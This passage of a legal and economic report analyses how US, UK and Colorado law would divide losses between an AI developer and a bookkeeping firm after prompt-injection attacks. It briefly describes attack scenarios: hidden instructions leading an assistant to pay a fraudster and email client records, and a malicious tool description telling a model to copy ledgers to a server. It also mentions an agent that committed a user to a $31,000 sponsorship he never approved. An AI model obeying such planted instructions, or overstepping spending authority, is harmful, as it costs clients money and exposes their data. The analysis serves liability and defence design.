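The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that poor data security can be unfair. Hackers had broken into the hotel company's systems three times and stolen payment card data from more than 600,000 customers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test resembles Judge Hand's comparison of costs and risks.

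The FTC could apply this test to a company that gave an agent unchecked access to customers' records, or accuse a developer of deception if it falsely advertised immunity to prompt injection. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court limited what the FTC can order when it struck down an order to maintain reasonable security as too vague to enforce. Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the bookkeeping clients could only cite an FTC case as evidence of what reasonable security requires.

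Every US state has a law on reporting data breaches, but the laws differ in what data they cover and how quickly companies must act. California requires a business that holds data for someone else to tell the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. Since January 2026, the owner has generally had 30 days to tell the people affected. The bookkeeping firm would therefore inform its clients, and the clients would inform the people in their records, much as under the GDPR. California's law covers only certain data, such as a name together with a Social Security number, so it might not cover a list of unpaid invoices.

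California also lets consumers sue some businesses when poor security leads to the theft of such data, without proving how much they lost. Damages currently range from $107 to $799 per person per incident, so a leak affecting 1,000 people could cost at least $107,000. But this right applies mainly to larger companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. A small bookkeeping firm and its clients would probably fall below the thresholds, and the people in the ledgers would then have to prove their losses under ordinary state law.

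## Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

If the developer and the bookkeeping firm are both liable for the clients' $500,000 loss, someone still has to divide it between them. None of the laws discussed so far fixes the shares. How much each should bear depends partly on what the division is meant to achieve.

### Compensation, prevention and fairness

The clients want compensation, so the best rule for them is one that puts the loss on a defendant that can pay. Future clients gain more from prevention, which requires the loss to fall on companies that can reduce the risk. Fairness is harder to measure. The firm saved labour by using the assistant and decided what it could do, the developer earned $24,000 a year from a model it knew to be imperfect, and the clients had no say in any of this.

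Economists give prevention the most weight. According to FindLaw's summary, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that accident law, apart from doing justice, should minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, argues that compensation alone cannot justify the liability system, because insurance compensates victims much more cheaply. He cites estimates that administering lawsuits costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. At that rate, paying the clients $500,000 would cost at least another $500,000 in legal fees, experts and time. His argument depends on victims being able to buy insurance against the loss, which is doubtful for a risk that many insurers are trying to exclude.

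### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

The simplest way to encourage prevention is to put the whole loss on the least-cost avoider. In the negligence example, the developer's detector stops three quarters of the attacks. If the firm's checks work independently of the detector, they stop nine tenths of the rest, and the two controls together cut the yearly chance of the loss from 2% to 0.05%.

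The last two columns add the cost of the controls to the expected loss.

| Controls in place | Yearly chance of the loss | Yearly cost of the controls | Total with $500,000 at stake | Total with $5 million at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's detector only | 0.5% | $1,000 | $3,500 | $26,000 |
| Firm's checks only | 0.2% | $4,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
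| Both | 0.05% | $5,000 | $5,250 | $7,500 |

It is cheapest for the developer to act alone when $500,000 is at stake, but both parties should act when the stake is $5 million. On these figures, neither control is worth buying when less than about $67,000 is at stake. The detector alone is best from there to about $889,000, and both controls are best above that.

The firm decides where it falls on this scale by choosing how much money and how many records the assistant can reach. The developer may never learn the amount. A firm that could limit the possible loss to $10,000 at little cost would have an expected loss of only $200 a year and would need neither control. Granting fewer permissions is therefore also a safeguard, and only the deployer can adopt it. A court that asks only who could have added the cheapest safeguard would overlook this.

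The ranking also changes if the checks prevent another $4,000 a year of ordinary invoice fraud, because their net cost is then zero. With $500,000 at stake, the checks alone would cost $1,000 in total, compared with $1,250 for both controls and $3,500 for the detector alone, so the firm would become the least-cost avoider.

The case for both controls at $5 million is stronger, but it depends on the controls catching different attacks. The detector is worth its cost if it stops at least a tenth of the attacks that would get past the checks.

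### Why both companies need a reason to take care

Suppose $5 million is at stake and the firm must bear every loss. The firm will buy the checks, but the developer has no financial reason to supply the detector, and the yearly total is $14,000. If the developer must bear every loss instead, it will supply the detector, but the firm will drop its checks to save $4,000, and the total is $26,000. Using both controls would reduce the total to $7,500.

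Shavell analyses this problem for an injurer and a victim who can each reduce the risk. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. A negligence rule can motivate both if courts set the required level of care correctly. The injurer takes care to avoid liability, and the victim takes care because it bears any loss that still occurs.

The firm is in the victim's position relative to the developer, because it has to compensate its clients first. Suppose the developer pays only if it omitted the detector. If the firm has its checks in place, omitting the detector would expose the developer to $10,000 a year in expected liability, so the developer spends the $1,000 to include it. The firm then bears the remaining losses. Including expected losses, it pays $6,500 a year with its checks and $25,000 without them, so it keeps the checks. Darapaneni, Padmaja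 and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same reasoning to the AI supply chain and warn that any party without liability will tend to invest too little in safety.

Shavell's injurers and victims are strangers, but the developer and the firm have a contract. A firm that had to bear every loss could buy the detector, since spending $1,000 would save it $7,500. This works for an optional extra with a known effect, but less well for the model's training, which the firm cannot inspect or buy separately. Published attack success rates are only a rough guide to how well the training will protect the firm.

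Under negligence, clients also bear the expected losses that remain after reasonable care, here $2,500 a year with both controls in place and $5 million at stake. AI bookkeeping then looks cheaper than it is, and too many firms will offer it. Strict liability would include those losses in the price. But Shavell finds that no standard rule gives both parties the right incentives when both their care and their amount of activity matter. Mistakes by courts can also leave a developer unsure of the required standard, and it might then set its detector so strictly that it blocks honest invoices.

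### Dividing the $500,000

Suppose the clients have proved their case against both companies, and the court assigns 40% of the fault to the developer and 60% to the firm. Assuming the developer is liable favors the clients, since it may owe them no duty to avoid causing purely financial losses.

#### Where the percentages come from

No formula produces the 40% and 60% shares. In the negligence example, the missing detector alone would have prevented $7,500 of expected loss, and the missing checks alone $9,000. Dividing fault in proportion to those amounts would put about 45% on the developer and 55% on the firm. But the detector was also much cheaper, so after costs it would have saved $6,500, compared with $5,000 for the checks. Dividing fault in proportion to those net savings would put about 57% on the developer. Courts weigh such considerations without calculating them, and each ten percentage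 points of fault shifts $50,000 of the loss from one party to the other.

Juries may also be tempted to blame the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's data. About 36% of those who passed a comprehension check assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked for a new division of fault.

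When the AI was removed, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than to the company behind the AI in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%. After the researchers allowed for the possibility that people had simply scaled up everyone else's share, 27% of the judgments still shifted blame away from the company.

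None of the cases involved prompt injection, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would. The study also treats the company that trains the AI and the company that offers it as one party, because Nguyen and colleagues think the two would mostly settle their shares by contract. The bookkeeping firm is closest to the user in these cases, so a jury that instinctively blamed "the AI" might end up increasing the firm's share more than the developer's.

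#### Several liability, joint liability and contribution

Under several liability, each company owes the clients only its own share, so the developer pays $200,000 and the firm $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the clients can collect the whole $500,000 from either company. If they collect it from the firm, the firm can claim a contribution of $200,000 from the developer, and the final shares are the same.

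The developer's contract cap can change that result. If the cap covers contribution claims and the clients collect from the firm, the firm recovers only $24,000 from the developer and bears the other $476,000. But the cap does not limit what the developer owes the clients. If they collect from the developer instead, it pays $500,000 and can claim $300,000 from the firm, or more if the customer's indemnity allows it. The clients' choice of defendant could therefore shift $176,000 from one company to the other without changing what the clients receive or how much either company was at fault.

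The choice of rule matters most to the clients when the firm has no money or insurance left. Several liability then gives them $200,000 from the developer and leaves them $300,000 short. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $500,000 from the developer, which then has a worthless claim against the firm.

| Situation | Developer bears | Firm bears | Clients bear |
|---|---|---|---|
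| Several liability, both can pay | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, full contribution | $200,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, firm pays first and the cap applies | $24,000 | $476,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, firm insolvent | $200,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability, firm insolvent | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Making a company with 40% of the fault pay the whole loss keeps $300,000 of it from falling on clients who had no fault, though the result may seem harsh.

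California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses, but some other US states apply it only to a defendant whose fault passes a threshold, often 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold, the firm would be liable to the clients for the whole loss and the developer for only $200,000, even if the firm could not pay.

If one of three liable companies cannot pay, courts that reallocate its share usually divide it between the other two in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault bore 20% and 80% of the liability.

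Some states let a jury assign fault to a wrongdoer who is not in court, which can also distort the shares. If a jury assigned half the fault to the fraudster and split the rest 40:60 between the developer and the firm, several liability would reduce the developer's payment to $100,000 and the firm's to $150,000, and the clients would lose $250,000. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a defendant that failed to protect someone from a particular intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share, which avoids this result. That rule seems right here because the detector and the checks both exist to stop fraudsters.

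Insolvency also weakens the incentive to prevent attacks, a difficulty Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. A firm with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, even if its assistant controls $5 million of clients' money. The checks would reduce its expected liability by at most $1,800 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $4,000 on them. Requiring firms to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets would help. Joint liability helps indirectly, because a developer that may have to pay for its customers' failures has a reason to ask whether they are insured.

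### Competing proposals for who should pay

#### The deployer pays

Schneier compares AI agents to a deployer's human agents. He argues that if companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace human workers with it. Making the deployer pay is simple for victims, who usually know whose agent harmed them, and it puts the loss on the company that chose the agent's permissions.

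The main weakness of making the deployer pay for every loss is that the deployer cannot repair the model. The rule should lead deployers to look for more resistant models and developers to compete to supply them, but only if deployers can compare models. A deployer may also be too small to pay. The comparison with human employees is limited too, because a company that hires a bookkeeper is not relying on one supplier whose error could affect thousands of other companies' bookkeepers on the same day.

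#### Strict liability for the developer

Shapira and colleagues describe legal scholars who expect product liability to push companies towards safer agents. Some of these scholars would also let courts take away profits that a company earned unjustly at others' expense. In the bookkeeping case, courts would recover little this way, because the developer received only $24,000 a year from the firm, before subtracting the developer's costs.

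The main objection is still that a fully protected deployer has less reason to limit its assistant's powers. Letting the developer recover money from a careless deployer would restore that reason, but would also bring back the disputes about fault that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

#### Division by control

Other writers would divide the loss according to what each company could have done to prevent it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. In *Delegation Rights* (2026), Zhang and Xu study agents that operate a user's account on someone else's platform. They would assign responsibility for each risk to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it, and require insurance or a bond for high-risk agents.

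The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination claims over decisions that automated systems influence, such as hiring or lending. It applies from January 1, 2027. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. The law also generally voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's fault.

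In the bookkeeping case, such a rule would probably remove the firm's uncapped indemnity. It might also free the developer from all liability if the developer never offered its model for making payments.

The most serious difficulty with dividing liability by control is that a company can choose to have less control. A developer could avoid monitoring, say little about suitable uses and sell only a general-purpose model. *Governing AI Agents* raises the related concern that a higher standard of care for specialised agents might discourage large developers from building them. Courts can partly address this problem by considering the control a company could reasonably have kept, as well as the control it had.

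Proof is the other difficulty. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes borrowing from the Superfund law, under which US companies pay to clean up toxic waste. Each contributor would be liable for a share and would have to produce evidence to dispute it. The developer would then have to show that its missing detector would have made no difference, which is reasonable because it can run the tests more easily than the clients.

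#### Yao's interaction-based framework

Yao divides responsibility according to how the harmful step relates to the task a human gave the agent. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to find him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Yao treats the deal as a means the agent chose to reach an authorised goal, and compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client controls the result but not the method. Liability should therefore tend to fall on whoever built or deployed the agent without spending limits, unless the user knowingly gave it authority to make such a deal.

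If the agent instead pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a legal term for abandoning the employer's business altogether. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

In the bookkeeping case, the $300,000 payment looks like a bad means of processing invoices, while emailing the records served none of the firm's goals. Yao's categories would therefore put the $300,000 on the firm, because it gave the assistant its payment powers, and the $200,000 for the emailed records on "the developer". This matches the 40:60 split only if "the developer" means the company that trained the model. Yao uses the term for the company that built the agent and could have added confirmation steps, which here is also the firm. His framework is better at separating users from suppliers than at dividing a loss between two suppliers.

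It also fits an attack awkwardly. An employee on a frolic pursues private purposes, whereas the assistant was deceived while doing the firm's work. An employer would normally still be liable if a forged letter fooled its clerk. Still, separating the two losses is useful because the companies' shares of fault may differ between them.

#### A fixed split

The UK already uses a fixed split for scams that trick someone into sending a bank payment. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) explains that since October 2024 the sending and receiving firms have each paid half of the victim's refund. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives the maximum refund as £85,000 per claim. The victim does not have to prove that either firm was careless.

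Evidence on the UK reimbursement rule has become more favourable since early critics called it an "expensive refund mechanism" that did not stop scams, as reported in Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026). Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that the rule cut losses by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Payment firms reported stronger controls on both sending and receiving, as Shavell's argument would predict when both sides bear part of the loss. The regulator also found no evidence of significant moral hazard (carelessness by people who expect a refund), according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

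The bookkeeping clients probably could not use the UK rule. PSR (2026) explains that it protects individuals, and small businesses and charities with an annual income under £1 million, but only when someone has been deceived into sending the payment, and here the assistant sent it. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* adds that the rule excludes international transfers and that a firm can refuse a claim from someone who was particularly careless.

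A similar rule for AI agents would make each company pay $250,000. It would save much of the cost of arguing about fault, but a developer with an excellent detector would pay as much as one with none. Paying half the loss may also give a company too little reason to take care. If $1 million were at stake and the detector were in place, the checks would cost $4,000 and prevent $4,500 of expected loss. The firm would save only its half, $2,250, so it would leave them out.

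### Testing the proposals on harder cases

The bookkeeping case has one model supplier, one business deployer and one outside attacker. The proposals differ more when those facts change.

| Proposal | Bookkeeping case | Open-weight model | Consumer agent | Malicious third-party tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays | Firm pays $500,000 | Deployer | The consumer, unless the seller counts as the deployer | Deployer |
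| Strict developer liability | Developer pays $500,000 | Developer, even of a free model | Developer | Developer, even if it never saw the tool |
| Division by control | Shared, 40:60 on the assumed figures | Mostly the deployer | Mostly the seller | Tool supplier and whoever approved the tool |
| Yao's framework | Mostly or entirely the firm, as the agent's builder | The agent's builder | Usually the seller | Depends on the task and the log |
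| Fixed 50:50 split | $250,000 each | Half from the developer | Half from the consumer, unless two companies share the refund | Unclear with three companies |

#### An open-weight model

If the firm downloads a free model with published weights and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot see the prompts, update the firm's copy or charge the firm more for a risky use. A liability cap based on the firm's fees would be zero.

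The firm can install a detector itself, so it can now use both controls. Making it pay for the loss gives it a reason to buy whichever controls are worth their cost, and the argument for sharing the loss becomes much weaker. Strict liability would make the developer cover the losses of strangers who pay it nothing, and might well end free releases. The developer could still deserve a share of the loss if it had concealed bad test results or advertised the model as safe for unattended payments.

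The case against the developer weakens further if the firm retrains the model and removes its resistance to injections. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing safeguards should shift liability from the developer to the deployer or user. The paper discusses models that customers access over the internet, but its argument applies more strongly to downloaded weights, which the developer cannot take back.

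#### A consumer agent

The retired teacher in the product liability example bought a finished assistant. Suppose a hidden instruction makes it send €40,000 of her savings to a fraudster. If the deployer is whoever puts the system to use and decides what it can access, she is the deployer, and she recovers nothing under a rule that the deployer pays. A 50:50 split with the seller would cost her €20,000. The UK rule avoids this by dividing the cost of the refund between two companies and assigning none of it to the victim.

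Strict liability works best here, for the same reasons as with her photographs. She would probably not sue over a small loss, even with a good case, because the lawsuit would cost more than she could recover. An automatic refund would therefore suit her better than a right to prove carelessness. Her own choices should count against her only if they were informed. Yao would allow a specific, well-explained waiver to increase a user's share of the fault, but not a general permission for the AI to act automatically.

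#### A malicious third-party tool

Now suppose the firm adds a currency converter from an outside supplier, and the supplier has hidden in the tool's description an instruction to copy client ledgers to the supplier's server. A model has to read a tool's description to know how to use it, so the firm exposed the model to the hidden instruction by adding the converter.

The supplier is the wrongdoer and should pay first if anyone can find it. Otherwise, the division should depend on who vouched for the tool. If the firm found the tool on an unknown website, the firm should bear most of the loss. If the developer listed it in its own store as checked and safe, the firm had good reason to trust it, and the developer should bear much more. Dividing the loss by control can reflect this difference, while the simpler rules produce the same result in both cases.

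A fixed split also fits these attacks poorly because the number of companies involved varies. A bank transfer has a sending firm and a receiving firm, but an attack on an agent can involve a developer, an application builder, a tool supplier, a store and a deployer. If the loss were split equally, each company's share would depend on how many companies were in the chain, and a corporate group could change its share by splitting into two companies.

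### Questions for deciding a case

The order matters because some answers make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Did hostile text cause the loss? If the cause was a stolen password or an ordinary model error, other rules apply. Where there are several losses, such as a payment and a leak, answer the remaining questions separately for each.
2. How much can the victim recover from the attacker, or from a bank that has frozen the money? Only the rest needs dividing.
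3. Which companies are legally liable to this victim for this kind of loss? If only one is, it owes the victim everything, and the other companies matter only through their contracts with it.
4. What could each liable company reasonably have done before the attack, what would it have cost, and would it have stopped this attack? A company whose only omission would have made no difference should bear no share.
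5. Who raised the stakes or weakened the system? Look for broad permissions, removed safeguards, unapproved tools and misleading promises of safety, and increase the share of the company responsible.
6. What range of percentages can the evidence support? If 30% and 50% are equally defensible for the developer, $100,000 of a $500,000 loss depends on judgement, and the companies may do better to settle than to pay experts to argue over it.
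7. Is liability several or joint, and can every liable company pay? Decide here who bears the share of an insolvent company or an absent attacker.
8. Do caps, indemnities or insurance policies move the cost between the companies? Apply these last, because they can change what the developer and the deployer finally bear but should not reduce what a victim who never agreed to them receives.
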